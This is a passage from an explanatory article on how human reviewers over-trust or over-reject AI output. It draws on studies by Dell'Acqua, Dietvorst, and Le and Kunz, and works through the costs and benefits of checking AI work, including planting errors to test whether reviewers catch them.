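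Warnings are easy to give, but it is doubtful how well they work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced the bias that participants, who were not medical experts, acquired from an AI in a simulated medical task. Google DeepMind's warnings, by contrast, did not prevent over-reliance. Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is still developing training for teachers based on this idea, so it is only advice for now.

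### Rejecting correct output

A reviewer can also be too suspicious of AI. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes research by Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", in which people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters in his trial that their AI was almost always correct, with an accuracy above 99%. They still made the wrong decision about 15% of the time, so nearly all their errors came from rejecting correct advice. They did not follow the AI consistently even after receiving feedback on eight applications.

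Dell'Acqua also presents a mathematical model in which distrusting an AI never makes decisions worse. The model assumes that anyone who checks gets the right answer. The recruiters in his experiment were right only 72% of the time without AI, so more checking could easily have made their decisions worse. The model applies better to tasks where checking gives a definite answer, such as looking up whether a book exists, than to tasks that need difficult judgement.

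Several remedies for complacency could therefore backfire by making reviewers reject correct answers. If a company punishes reviewers for approving errors but not for rejecting correct answers, their safest choice is to reject anything doubtful. Of Le and Kunz's six experiments, only 1A included correct output. In the other five, someone who rejected everything would have seemed perfectly vigilant. A company testing a remedy should mix correct and incorrect answers, then count both the errors reviewers catch and the correct answers they reject.

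### When less checking is rational

Checking the AI less can be a reasonable choice. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter follows the AI when the expected loss from its errors is smaller than the effort of checking. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of checking subtracts 0.10. If the AI is 80% likely to be right, following it is worth 0.80, so the recruiter checks, decides correctly and gets 0.90. If the AI is 95% likely to be right, following it is worth 0.95, so the recruiter doesn't check. The better AI raises the error rate from 0 to 5%, but the recruiter is better off because the effort saved is worth more than the errors.

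Skipping the check is still rational for the recruiter, but the company may want it done because errors hurt the company more. If an error costs the company five times what it costs the recruiter, a 5% chance of error gives the company an expected loss of 0.25, which is more than the cost of checking. Accountability could correct this by shifting more of the loss to the reviewer.

Checking an AI's work can also take longer than producing it. Hall gives American Banker the example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. Coney warns that people who try to check every output closely will tire themselves out and therefore miss more errors.

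A better AI can reduce the number of errors that reach customers even if reviewers become somewhat complacent. At the hypothetical company that sent 10,000 replies, 200 contained errors, and reviewers caught 60% of them and missed 80. If the AI improved enough to make only 100 errors, reviewers' catch rate would have to fall below 20% for more than 80 to reach customers.

Reduced checking is harder to defend as rational if it doesn't depend on the stakes. Skimming replies about opening hours is a sensible use of time if the reviewer still looks up the policy for every refund, but a reviewer who skims both is complacent. A company can tell which is happening by planting errors in both kinds of reply and comparing how many the reviewer catches.
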